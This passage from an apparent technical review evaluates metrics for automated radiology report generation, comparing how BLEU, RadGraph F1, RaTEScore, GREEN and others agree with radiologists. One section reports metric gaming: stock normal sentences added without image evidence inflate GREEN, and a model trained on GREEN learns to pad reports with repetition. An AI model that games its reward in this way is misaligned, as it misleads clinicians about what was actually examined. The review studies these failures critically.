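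Maye-Lasserre and colleagues conclude that the training objective is the bottleneck. The end-to-end model learns to predict the next word of the radiologist's report, and most of those words are the same for every patient. Learning the stock sentences removes most of the loss, so the model gains little from learning to recognize a faint abnormality. The classifier's loss, by contrast, depends only on its decisions about findings.

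This explanation is plausible for these models, but next-word training does not always have this result. In the same study, two other end-to-end models that used HLIP reached 0.240 and 0.316. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues, 2026) used the same objective, and its best model scored 0.495 on CT-RATE with Curia, the encoder with which the end-to-end model above scored 0.184. In that paper, changing the encoder shifted results by more than 10 points out of 100, while changing the language model usually shifted them by 2 to 5.

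Several differences could explain the contrast. Suprijadi and colleagues cropped each scan to the lungs, preserved more image detail, and tested many ways of passing it to the language model. They also saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the highest macro-F1 on separate validation cases, so they selected for correct findings even though the training objective rewarded predicting words. The encoder experiment therefore shows that next-word training can, but does not always, leave available evidence unused.

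The way a model generates text also contributes. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) trained one model on chest X-ray reports and had it describe 2,000 X-rays using six methods of choosing words. When it always took the most probable word, only 0.3% of its reports were unique, compared with 82% of the radiologists' reports. When it drew words at random from a moderately sharpened version of its probabilities, 97% were unique. The trained model was the same in both cases, so much of the repetition arose during generation.

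The repeated reports scored higher on BERTScore and ROUGE-L. Choosing the most probable word gave 0.78 and 0.29, while random sampling gave 0.73 and 0.19. Sampling also lowered the study's clinical metric, RaTEScore, from 0.55 to 0.48. A model that draws words at random will sometimes mention a rare finding, but not necessarily for the patient who has it.

CLarGen avoids part of this difficulty because its detector makes one decision per finding. A 60% chance of a nodule leads to a nodule in the report, however many ways there are to word it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues attribute CLarGen's remaining loss to errors by RadBERT rather than to the writing, but those errors probably explain only part of it. RadBERT has a macro-F1 of 0.982 on the radiologists' reports, according to *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026),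 and 12% of the detector's correct findings do not appear in CLarGen's reports.

### Accurate reports with high and low BLEU scores

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' study of template collapse is limited in scope. They tested their own remedy, CLarGen, against models they chose, using one dataset that *RadAgent* (2026) notes comes from a single center. They did not include the similar system introduced earlier in *CT-AGRG* (2024), which first predicts the abnormalities and then describes each one. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists that system's published macro-F1 on CT-RATE as 0.501. Evaluation procedures differ between papers, so the two systems may be about equally accurate, but the models that CLarGen beat by a large margin were weak.

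Other work confirms that an accurate system can have a low BLEU score. After ordinary training, Myronenko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward their model for listing the correct findings at the end of its report. The reports reached a macro-F1 of 0.592 but a BLEU-4 of only 0.115. The earlier CT-CHAT results they cite are a macro-F1 of 0.184 and a BLEU-4 of 0.198. Their model's BLEU score is low partly because it writes standardized sections, while the CT-RATE reports vary in style.

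Developers can recover some of the lost BLEU without giving up accuracy. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a chest X-ray model rewarded only for correct findings had an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Rewarding findings and BLEU together from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 but lowered F1 to 0.510. Rewarding findings first and adding BLEU later gave an F1 of 0.516 and a BLEU-4 of 0.097. BLEU-4 doubled while F1 hardly changed, so most of the difference was in the wording.

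*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves the training report that best fits the scan and uses it as a draft. A small language model then chooses up to 24 questions about the scan, such as whether a nodule is present and where it is, and an image model answers them. The language model learned which questions to ask from a reward that gives rare findings more weight. An editor then replaces, adds or deletes only the sentences that the answers affect. On CT-RATE, the system had both the highest macro-F1 (0.535) and the highest BLEU-4 (0.257) in its comparison. The unedited sentences keep the radiologists' wording, which raises BLEU, while the edits supply the patient's own findings.

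New work still features BLEU prominently. In *DiffVP*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize existing CT report models for producing overly generic text, but their summary lists gains in BLEU first, followed by the model's F1 of 0.421 for clinical findings.

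## Testing the metrics against radiologists

Clinical scores such as macro-F1 can mislead too, so researchers test the metrics themselves. Radiologists count the errors in a set of candidate reports, and Kendall's tau measures how closely a metric's scores agree with those counts. Researchers often reverse the sign of tau so that a higher value is better, and the figures below follow that convention.

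How closely a metric agrees with radiologists depends heavily on which candidate reports they read. Corbière and colleagues report that GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to find errors, had a tau of 0.63 on one test and 0.16 on another.

### Six radiologists and 200 reports

The best-known test is ReXVal, first described in 2022. It contains the impression sections of 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR. For each one, the developers searched about 185,000 other reports for the closest match according to each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. This produced four candidates per reference, all written by radiologists about other examinations. The developers wanted candidates similar enough to the reference for radiologists to pinpoint individual errors.

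Six radiologists then counted each candidate's errors in six categories:

- unsupported findings
- omissions
- wrong locations
- wrong severity
- comparisons with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- missing descriptions of a change since an earlier scan

They also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

In one case, the reference report described low lung volumes and a partial collapse at the base of both lungs. The generated report with the highest RadGraph F1 mentioned the low volumes but not the collapse, while the one with the highest BERTScore mentioned both.

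### From labels to entities

CheXbert is a neural network that replaces the hand-written rules of the CheXpert labeler. It uses the same 14 labels, 13 for common observations and one for "no finding". To compare two reports, developers calculate either an F1 score from the reports' labels or the cosine similarity of the network's numerical representations of the reports.

A finding outside the 14 labels has no effect on the label F1. For example, no label covers free air under the diaphragm, which can mean that the bowel is perforated, so a candidate report that omits the free air can still get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues note that a newer labeler, SRR-BERT, has 55 labels. This reduces the problem but does not remove it.

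RadGraph F1 does not depend on a list of diseases. A model trained on chest X-ray reports marks the words that name body parts and observations, and records whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain. These marked words are the report's entities. The model also identifies relations between them, such as a nodule being located at the top of the lung. Two entities match if they have the same word and the same label, and two relations match if they have the same type and connect matching entities. In the version developed with ReXVal, the score is the average of two F1 scores:

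$$\text{RadGraph F1} = \frac{F_1(\text{entities}) + F_1(\text{relations})}{2}$$

A rare finding therefore counts if the model recognizes the words for it, but no more than anything else. Suppose a reference has 20 entities, three of which describe a nodule. A candidate that reproduces only the other 17 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.85, so its entity F1 is still 0.92.

RadGraph F1 requires identical words, which also makes it sensitive to phrasing. Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), in *ReXamine-Global*, describe a candidate report with five errors that scored 0.62 and another with one error that scored 0.35. The second report replaced "normal" with a phrase about the "acceptable range", which produced different entities.

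### Combining scores and weighting entities

RadCliQ combines several metrics into a prediction of how many errors radiologists would count. ReXVal's developers fitted its first version by linear regression:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,b - 0.526\,g$$

Here *b* and *g* are the candidate's BLEU and RadGraph F1 scores, measured in standard deviations from the average. The formula predicts 1.64 errors for an average candidate and 0.56 for one that scores a standard deviation above average on both metrics. Later versions also use BERTScore and CheXbert similarity.

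RadCliQ is a regression on these component scores, so an omitted finding affects it only if it lowers one of them. The developers also fitted the first version to the same 200 reports they used to measure its agreement with radiologists, which makes that agreement look better than it would on new reports.

RaTEScore gives some entities more weight than others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, trained a model to sort entities into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the last two in negated form. A second model converts each entity into an embedding that places synonyms close together. For each entity *j* in one report, the metric finds the most similar entity in the other and computes a weighted average:

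$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The similarity $s_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, reduced by a penalty if their types differ, for example when one report asserts an effusion and the other denies it. The weight $w_j$ depends on the two types. The metric computes *S* in both directions and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, as F1 does with precision and recall.

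Suppose the reference describes a nodule, no effusion and no pneumothorax, and the candidate omits the nodule. Everything in the candidate has a match in the reference, so *S* is 1 in that direction. In the other direction, the nodule still gets some credit from the nearest entity in the candidate, say 0.25 after the penalty. With equal weights, *S* in this direction is 0.75 and the final score is 0.86. If the nodule has three times the weight of each normal finding, *S* falls to 0.55 and the final score to 0.71.

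Zhao and colleagues also added 33,605 sentences from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, to help the model recognize rarer conditions. This makes a rare finding more likely to affect the score. But the weights depend on the type of entity, so a collapsed lung and a harmless scar can have the same weight if both are abnormalities.

In a separate test, the researchers had a language model rewrite each of 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. The last column shows how often each metric scored the synonymous version higher.

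| | Tau with total errors on ReXVal | Synonymous version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.527 | 67.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.515 | 46.3% |
| BERTScore | 0.511 | 14.0% |
| CheXbert | 0.499 | 66.6% |
| BLEU | 0.462 | 11.9% |

BERTScore and RaTEScore have almost the same tau on ReXVal, but BERTScore rarely gave the higher score to the version with the right meaning. A high tau on ReXVal is therefore weak evidence that a metric can detect a contradiction.

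### How length and selection raise agreement

Corbière and colleagues compared established metrics with a much simpler measure, the number of words in the candidate. The table shows tau on ReXVal, on the machine-written texts of RadEval, and on MetricEval-BodyCT, their own test with CT reports. The RadEval column uses only significant errors, and the others use all errors.

| | ReXVal | RadEval | MetricEval-BodyCT |
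|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Word count | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

On ReXVal, word count did better than RadGraph F1 and nearly as well as GREEN. On RadEval, it did better than every metric in the table. (Some ReXVal figures differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, probably because research teams implement the metrics differently.)

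A longer candidate makes more statements, so it can contain more errors. It also tends to score lower on text overlap. A 10-word candidate that shares eight words with a 10-word reference has a ROUGE-L of 0.80, while a 40-word candidate that shares the same eight words has a ROUGE-L of 0.32. Because the longer candidate will usually have more errors, ROUGE-L will usually rank the two correctly, even though it doesn't measure whether any statement is true.

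Zhao and colleagues raised a related objection to ReXVal, which treats a one-sentence report and a twenty-sentence report as equally good if they have the same number of errors. In part of their own benchmark, they divided the number of errors by the number that could have occurred. However, they too selected the candidates using metrics, including RaTEScore itself.

Selection can raise a metric's agreement in another way. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) calculates tau separately for the candidates each metric selected for ReXVal, counting only significant errors.

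| | Selected by BLEU | Selected by BERTScore | Selected by CheXbert | Selected by RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CheXbert | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

BLEU and CheXbert did best on the candidates they had selected, probably because ordinary references have closer matches than unusual ones. Many reports in the collection say there is no acute disease, so a reference that says the same has a perfect match with no errors. A reference with a rare combination of findings has no close match, so even its best candidate has a low score and several errors. The metric's scores then agree with the radiologists' judgments because the scores reflect how common the reference is. This agreement doesn't show whether the metric can choose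 the better of two reports on the same patient.

The effect is not uniform. BERTScore and RadGraph F1 did better on the candidates selected using BLEU than on those selected using their own scores. The estimates are also imprecise because each column has only 50 candidates. None of the candidates were selected using ROUGE-L, yet its tau ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.39 to 0.57 for RaTEScore and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN.

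RadEval avoids this kind of selection because its candidates are the actual output of three report generators. Xu and colleagues found that CheXbert's agreement with radiologists on RadEval was slightly negative, at −0.074, meaning that candidates with higher CheXbert scores tended to have more significant errors.

### A CT test with length held constant

MetricEval-BodyCT controls for length and selection. Corbière and colleagues took reports on 100 CT scans, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis, and had a language model write three candidate reports for each. The candidates for a scan share one writing style and are similar in length but contain different numbers of deliberate errors, from none to seven. Two of four radiologists read each candidate without knowing which errors the researchers had planned.

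Word count had a tau of 0.02, as the design intended, and the text-overlap metrics did little better. GREEN's drop to 0.16 has more than one possible cause, because CT reports are also longer than chest X-ray reports and contain many measurements. Two newer automatic metrics based on language models scored higher, with CRIMSON reaching 0.44 and the researchers' own RadMatch reaching 0.53.

None of the metrics was good at identifying which candidates had more omissions. The two radiologists' counts of missed findings correlated with each other at a tau of 0.66. GREEN's score correlated with those counts at −0.03, and the best metric, RadFact, reached only 0.18. This comparison is harsh because it used each metric's overall score to predict one kind of error, and omissions made up only 9% of the errors. The candidates differed in how many findings they missed in only 33 of the 100 studies.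 Even so, a metric can agree fairly well with total error counts and be almost useless for detecting omissions.

### Radiologists disagree about significance

The researchers had planned every error in MetricEval-BodyCT to be clinically significant. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. Most errors were unsupported findings, and the radiologists considered 71% of those insignificant, often because the added finding was benign.

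The radiologists also agreed less about whether an error was significant than about whether it existed. The tau between two radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. They read carefully, though. In 32 readings of the 16 candidates with no planned errors, they logged only three errors and considered none significant.

This disagreement makes a metric's score harder to interpret. A tau of 0.40 with significant errors equals the agreement between two radiologists, although it looks poor. A consistent metric can exceed that figure, because comparing it with a radiologist introduces only one person's inconsistencies instead of two people's.

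ReXVal has a similar problem, which its totals partly hide. The radiologists' agreement on total errors was 0.81, but Li, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the error categories separately in *ReEvalMed*. The average correlation between two radiologists' counts was 0.41 to 0.45 for significant omissions, depending on which metric had selected the candidates, and 0.21 to 0.30 for insignificant omissions. ReXVal also does not record why a radiologist considered an error significant.

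### Serious errors and harmless rewording

*ReEvalMed* uses a more direct test than error counts. The researchers used a language model to change one aspect of a report at a time, such as a location, a measurement or a negation. Of the 400 resulting pairs, half contain a clinically significant error and half contain a harmless change. Clinicians checked all of them. A good metric should give the harmless changes higher scores. The table shows average scores out of 100.

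| | Significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Only CheXbert and GREEN scored the harmless changes higher, and the differences were small. CheXbert's labels do not record location, so when the error was a wrong location, such as a rib fracture on the wrong side, its average score was 99.9, compared with 66.6 for GREEN.

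The design exaggerates the contrast because Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors but often reduced the harmless pairs to the changed phrase. They did this so that a metric could not score well just by rewarding overall similarity. The table therefore shows that correct text around a serious error can outweigh the error in a metric's score, but not that the metrics would score a serious error higher than a harmless change if both reports had the same surrounding text.

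A smaller test, which used only four reports and introduced increasingly serious errors, had the same limitation. Every metric's average score rose when the researchers moved from harmless factual changes to a single significant error, partly because the harmless changes altered more words.

### Reports from other hospitals

Writing style can affect a metric's score more than errors do. Banerjee and colleagues collected 240 chest X-ray reports from six hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR without changing its content, then inserted a few errors to create a candidate report. The researchers scored each candidate against both the original report and the rewrite without errors.

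The table shows the lowest and highest hospital averages, followed by the range of correlations with physicians' error counts. A positive correlation means that the metric agrees with the physicians.

| | Score, original style | Score, matching style | Correlation, original style | Correlation, matching style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.69 to 0.74 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
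| BERTScore | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.85 to 0.87 | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.36 to 0.52 | 0.65 to 0.71 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.83 | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |

Matching the style increased BLEU-2 by a factor of roughly three or more at every hospital, although the candidate reports and their errors were the same. A developer could mistake such an increase for a large clinical improvement. Of the seven metrics tested, only FineRadScore, which had GPT-4 count the lines that needed correction, did not change significantly with style. It was also the only metric with a positive correlation at every hospital, ranging from 0.34 to 0.60 when the original reports were used.

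BLEU-2 tended to give higher scores to candidates with more errors. Length may again be responsible, but in the opposite direction from ReXVal. In the researchers' examples, a much wordier candidate produced from a one-sentence reference had one error and a BLEU-2 of 0.09. A candidate produced from a long, detailed reference had six errors and a BLEU-2 of 0.42, because the two texts shared more phrases.

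Each hospital contributed only 40 reports, so some of the variation between hospitals is probably due to chance. Only two physicians counted the errors, and one of them was still training as a radiologist.

### Comparing reports with the image

All these tests treat the reference as correct. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) instead asked two radiologists to judge reports against the X-rays. The medical model MedGemma had written ten reports for each of 97 examinations. For each of 12 categories, the radiologists recorded whether the report was correct and whether the category was relevant to the patient. A report was acceptable if it had no wrong or missing information in a relevant category.

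By this standard, 39.4% of the 970 generated reports were acceptable. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. If an original report omits a real finding, a metric that uses that report as its reference will count a correct mention of the finding as an error.

The researchers compared the share of acceptable reports for each examination with the average scores of 14 metrics and variants. GREEN had the highest rank correlation, 0.700, followed by RadCliQ at 0.479, BERTScore at 0.467, RaTEScore at 0.402, RadGraph F1 at 0.372 and BLEU at 0.273. The F1 for CheXbert's positive labels had a correlation of −0.126, which is not distinguishable from zero. Kontogeorgis and colleagues point out that CheXbert counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each.

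GREEN does much better here than on RadEval or the CT test, but this comparison is easier in one respect because it averages over ten reports. The average shows whether a metric can identify the examinations on which MedGemma did well, but not whether it can pick the best of the ten reports for one patient. The study also covers only one report generator, and its 12 categories could miss a rare finding that belongs to none of them.

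## Raising a clinical score by adding normal sentences

GREEN correlated most strongly with radiologists' reading of the X-rays themselves among the metrics compared. Yet a developer can raise a system's GREEN score without making the system detect anything more in the image, because every statement that matches the reference counts toward the score, including statements that an organ is normal.

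### How GREEN combines matches and errors

To build the metric, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and then trained a smaller open model to write the same kind of analysis. The model lists the matched findings, on which the candidate and the reference agree. It also counts errors in the six categories that ReXVal's radiologists used, and labels each error as clinically significant or insignificant. The score is:

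$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors do not affect it.

One of the paper's sample analyses shows normal statements counting as matches. The candidate report puts a faint lung abnormality in the wrong place, which is one significant error. GPT-4 lists three matched findings: a possible infection behind the heart, clear spaces at the base of the lungs, and the sentence "No other notable findings". With three matches and one error, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If both reports had left out the two normal statements, the score would have been 1/2, or 0.50.

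A report whose only error is missing a tumor scores 4/5, or 0.80, if it has four matched normal findings, and 9/10, or 0.90, if it has nine. The five extra normal findings halve the penalty for missing the tumor, from 0.20 to 0.10. A second report might describe the tumor correctly and match three normal findings but get the size of a lymph node badly wrong. It would score 4/5, less than the report that misses the tumor but matches nine normal findings.

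A sentence that contradicts the reference can lower the score, so padding a report has a risk. Suppose a report has *m* matches and *e* significant errors, and the added sentences bring *a* more matches and *b* more significant errors. The new score is:

$$\frac{m+a}{m+e+a+b}$$

The new score always lies between the old score and *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of added sentences that match the reference and *b* is the number that are significant errors. Padding therefore raises the score whenever this fraction is higher than the old score, so a weaker report can gain from less accurate padding. For example, if three of ten stock sentences match the reference, two are significant errors and five have no effect, the fraction is 3/5. Adding them raises a poor report with four matches and six errors from 0.40 to 0.47, but lowers a good one with nine matches and one error from 0.90 to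 0.80.

### A stock sentence for every unmentioned organ

A team in Toronto added normal sentences to its reports in AMOS-MM, a 2024 competition for systems that write CT reports. The official metric was GREEN, and the team came second. *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (Baharoon, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps that add text to a report after the main model has written it.

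In the first step, a second model uses the scan to answer yes-or-no questions about common findings, such as whether there are nodules in the lung. Each answer becomes a positive or a negative sentence. The second step, which the team calls "naive normality", does not use the scan. Based on common findings in the dataset, the researchers compiled a list of organs and conditions for each body region, with a normal sentence for each item. A program searches the report for each item and adds the normal sentence if the item is missing. For example, if a chest report does not contain the word "heart", the program adds two sentences that each describe the heart as normal.

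The researchers measured the effect on 400 cases from two hospitals in Shenzhen, China. Each row of the table includes the steps above it.

| | GREEN, chest | GREEN, abdomen | GREEN, pelvis | GREEN, average | RaTEScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.243 | 0.358 | 0.499 | 0.366 | 0.573 | 0.272 |
| + answers to questions | 0.260 | 0.391 | 0.526 | 0.392 | 0.599 | 0.264 |
| + stock normal sentences | 0.287 | 0.415 | 0.708 | 0.470 | 0.601 | 0.207 |

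The stock sentences raised average GREEN by 0.078, three times as much as the questions did. When the team tried seven language models in the main system, the scores ranged only from 0.341 to 0.370. A keyword search, which cannot detect an abnormality, thus improved the official metric more than any choice among those models.

Most of the gain came from the pelvis, where the score rose by 0.182, compared with 0.027 for the chest and 0.024 for the abdomen. Baharoon and colleagues suspect the pelvis reports contain more normal findings for the stock sentences to match.

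Of the other metrics, RaTEScore hardly changed when the stock sentences were added, which the researchers suggest may show its robustness to "these types of tricks". BLEU fell by about a fifth, probably because many of the added word sequences do not occur in the references. A normal statement can therefore raise BLEU when it replaces other text, as in the chest X-ray experiments, but lower it when it makes a report longer.

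The paper's three sample reports show what the two steps add. In the first, the radiologist described an enlarged prostate with calcifications. The main model missed both, but the added text includes them, so the questions can recover real findings. But the same report lists a normal uterus. The second report combines a normal uterus with a calcified prostate, and the third, a chest report, lists no abnormality in the seminal vesicles, which are in the pelvis.

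The third report also shows the missing tumor problem, with a real but usually harmless abnormality. The radiologist noted that the artery to the right arm branches directly off the aorta and passes behind the esophagus, an uncommon variant that matters to a surgeon. The main model wrote five normal sentences and did not mention the artery. The two steps added ten more normal sentences, none of which mentioned it either.

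### The argument for complete reports

Baharoon and colleagues present the added sentences as a way to make reports complete. Radiologists in this dataset often state explicitly that an organ is normal, so a report that omits the pleura or the chest wall looks unfinished by comparison. The researchers believe that adding a normal sentence for an omitted organ makes the report more explicit without changing its meaning.

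Completeness is a reasonable goal, because if a report does not mention the liver, its reader cannot tell whether the liver looked normal or nobody assessed it. But the program adds its stock sentence without any new evidence. It checks only whether the word "liver" appears in the text, and the word could be missing because the model failed to recognize a tumor there. A doctor who reads that the liver is normal will assume that someone or something examined it. The first step is easier to defend because its negative sentences come from a model that used the scan, although that model can be wrong.

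The formula also gives little or no penalty for stock sentences that are wrong. Reporting a normal uterus in a male patient is absurd, but the score does not change if GREEN's language model classifies the error as insignificant. If the next patient is a woman whose radiologist described a normal uterus, the same sentence counts as a full match.

GREEN's counts may also be unreliable on such scans. Ostmeier and colleagues developed it mainly for chest X-rays and checked it on only 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports. Even after extra training on other kinds of scans, its count of matched findings was off by 3.6 on average, where the correct count averaged 8.6.

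The gain of 0.078 also does not show how much the stock sentences helped in the competition, because the published comparison uses the 400 validation cases, while the organizers ranked teams on hidden test cases. The team might have come second without the stock sentences.

### A test where normal sentences lowered the score

Corbière and colleagues obtained a different result when they padded all 200 candidate reports in ReXVal with the same kind of text. They measured the average change in GREEN scores and how well the scores agreed with the radiologists' error counts.

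| Added to each candidate | Change in GREEN | Tau with total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.62 |
| The whole report again | +0.08 | 0.63 |
| Five generic normal sentences | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Three hedged abnormal sentences | −0.32 | 0.23 |

Repeating a report raised its score, even though the repetition adds no information. The formula suggests that this happens because repetition can add matches without adding omissions. If the language model counts each repeated match again, a report with four matches and one omission goes from 4/5 to 8/9. If the report instead has four matches and one unsupported finding, and the model counts all five twice, the score stays at 4/5.

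The normal sentences lowered the score by 0.06, whereas the stock sentences in AMOS-MM raised it by 0.078. The most likely explanation is that the references differ. ReXVal's references are impressions, which usually focus on the main conclusions. Five generic normal sentences would match little in an impression, and some would contradict an abnormality it describes. The AMOS-MM references are full findings sections, and the team had based its stock sentences on common findings in the same dataset.

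The results within AMOS-MM support this explanation. The stock sentences raised the score most for the pelvis, where the researchers suspect that normal findings are most common. Corbière and colleagues also found that, on the abdomen and pelvis reports of AMOS-MM, a fixed normal report scored higher on GREEN than all ten models they tested, so normal statements evidently match many of the reference reports there.

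Three other differences may have contributed:

- Baharoon and colleagues added a sentence only when the report did not already mention the organ, so they were less likely to contradict a finding that the main model had described. Corbière and colleagues padded every report regardless of its content.
- The AMOS-MM reports started from a low score, which makes padding more likely to help. This cannot be the main reason, however, because the chest reports started lowest and gained much less than the pelvis reports.
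- The keyword search sometimes missed a paraphrase and added a statement the report already contained. The sample chest report states twice that the airways are open and twice that there is no fluid around the lungs. In the ReXVal test, repetition alone raised GREEN.

Neither team tested these explanations by adding the same sentences to reports with different kinds of references, so the two results show only that the effect of normal sentences on GREEN depends on the dataset.

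Padding can do harm even when it lowers the average score. Adding the five normal sentences also reduced GREEN's agreement with radiologists from 0.62 to 0.54, so the metric ranked the reports less accurately. The sentences were equally uninformative for every patient, but their effect on the score depended on what the patient's reference report contained.

### Training a model on GREEN

The AMOS-MM team wrote its stock sentences by hand, but a model trained to raise its GREEN score can learn to pad reports without anyone intending it. In *CheXalign* (2024), Hein, Chen and colleagues had the report generator CheXagent write four reports for each of 80,000 chest X-ray examinations and used GREEN to pick the best and worst. They then trained CheXagent with direct preference optimization, which makes the best report more likely and the worst less likely.

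Before this training, CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words, close to the radiologists' 58. With the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, they averaged 140 words, 2.5 times as long. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, verbatim or in paraphrase. This fits the ReXVal test, in which repetition raised GREEN, but is weaker evidence about normal sentences because the researchers did not report how much of the repeated text was normal. Four other training methods lengthened the reports less, by factors of 1.13 to 2.00.

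The choice of settings mattered as much as the training examples. Hein and colleagues next chose the settings with a version of GREEN that penalizes long reports:

$$\text{length-controlled GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(v, 1)}$$

Here *v* is the number of words in the candidate divided by the number in the reference. With the penalty, repeating a report no longer raises its score. If a candidate as long as its reference has a GREEN score of 0.80 and repeating it raises GREEN to 0.89, the repeated report's length-controlled score is 0.44. With the same training examples, the reports now averaged 69 words.

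But this version penalizes a report only if it is longer than the reference. If the reference has 60 words, a 30-word report that misses a tumor can add 30 words of normal findings without a penalty. But a report that is longer than the reference because it correctly gives more detail loses points.

Training on GREEN did improve the reports' clinical content. With the length-controlled settings, the average of four CheXbert F1 scores rose from 47.9 to 51.4 out of 100. Using BERTScore instead of GREEN to choose the better and worse reports raised the average to 53.7, even though BERTScore is not a clinical metric. The researchers suggest that the model may have exploited GREEN's weaknesses more than BERTScore's. BERTScore did not have this advantage with a newer model, CheXagent-2, which scored 55.1 before training, 56.4 after training with GREEN and 55.0 after training with BERTScore.

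Other metrics can push a model toward shorter reports instead. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compared four metrics as training rewards. Using RadGraph F1 as the reward produced very short reports that scored higher on that metric but on none of the others. Using BERTScore raised both BERTScore and GREEN, but the researchers cautioned that longer reports might explain part of the increase in GREEN.

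### Removing the credit for matches

A simpler remedy is to report the number of errors without dividing by anything. A missed tumor then counts as one error, however many normal sentences surround it. On ReXVal, GREEN's error count had a tau of 0.79 with the radiologists' total, compared with 0.63 for the GREEN score. Corbière and colleagues designed RadMatch to count errors in this way. In their padding test, repeating the reports raised its average error count by only 0.02 and adding normal sentences raised it by 0.08, so neither kind of padding improved the result.

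Ostmeier and colleagues included matches in the GREEN score because radiologists may prefer a report that gets more right than another with as many errors. To test this, they had two radiologists choose between pairs of reports on 100 X-rays. When the radiologists agreed, the GREEN score favored the report they chose in 62% of cases, and the error count did in 57%. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

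Another option is to count only matches on abnormal findings, as Baharoon and other colleagues later did in CRIMSON. They also wrote three test cases on how metrics handle normal findings, with rankings that three radiologists agreed on. GREEN failed all three test cases.

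## Weighting findings by rarity and by severity

An error count that gives no credit for normal sentences still treats a missed collapsed lung and a missed extra rib as one error each. Developers of clinical metrics have tried two ways to give important errors more weight. One weights abnormalities by how rare they are in the data, which requires only counting labels. The other weights them by how dangerous they are to the patient, which requires a medical judgment about every finding.

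### Balancing misses against false alarms

Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025), in *CRG Score*, wanted a metric on which a system gains nothing by calling every patient healthy or by reporting every disease for everyone. They start from labels, such as the 18 findings of the CT-RATE collection. Let *T* be the number of labels in the whole test set and *A* the number that are positive in the references. The raw score adds a weight *w* for each true positive, subtracts *w* for each omission and subtracts 1 for each unsupported finding:

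$$s = w\,(TP - FN) - FP$$

Correctly leaving out a disease earns nothing. A system that always reports a healthy patient scores −*wA*, and one that always reports everything scores *wA* − (*T* − *A*). Setting these two equal gives the weight, and a last step rescales the result:

$$w = \frac{T-A}{2A}, \qquad \text{CRG} = \frac{wA}{2wA - s}$$

A perfect set of reports scores 1, and both trivial strategies score 1/3. On CT-RATE, 10,535 of 54,702 labels are positive, so *w* is 2.1. The last row of the table follows from these counts.

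| | Accuracy | F1 | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM | 0.786 | 0.059 | 0.335 |
| Merlin | 0.787 | 0.160 | 0.352 |
| CT2Rep | 0.812 | 0.160 | 0.359 |
| CT-CHAT | 0.791 | 0.184 | 0.368 |
| Every finding "absent" | 0.807 | 0 | 0.333 |

Accuracy ranks the last row above three of the four models, while CRG ranks it below all of them. The margins look tiny, partly because of the scale. Substituting *w* into the formula simplifies it to:

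$$\text{CRG} = \frac{1}{3 - 2\,(R - F)}$$

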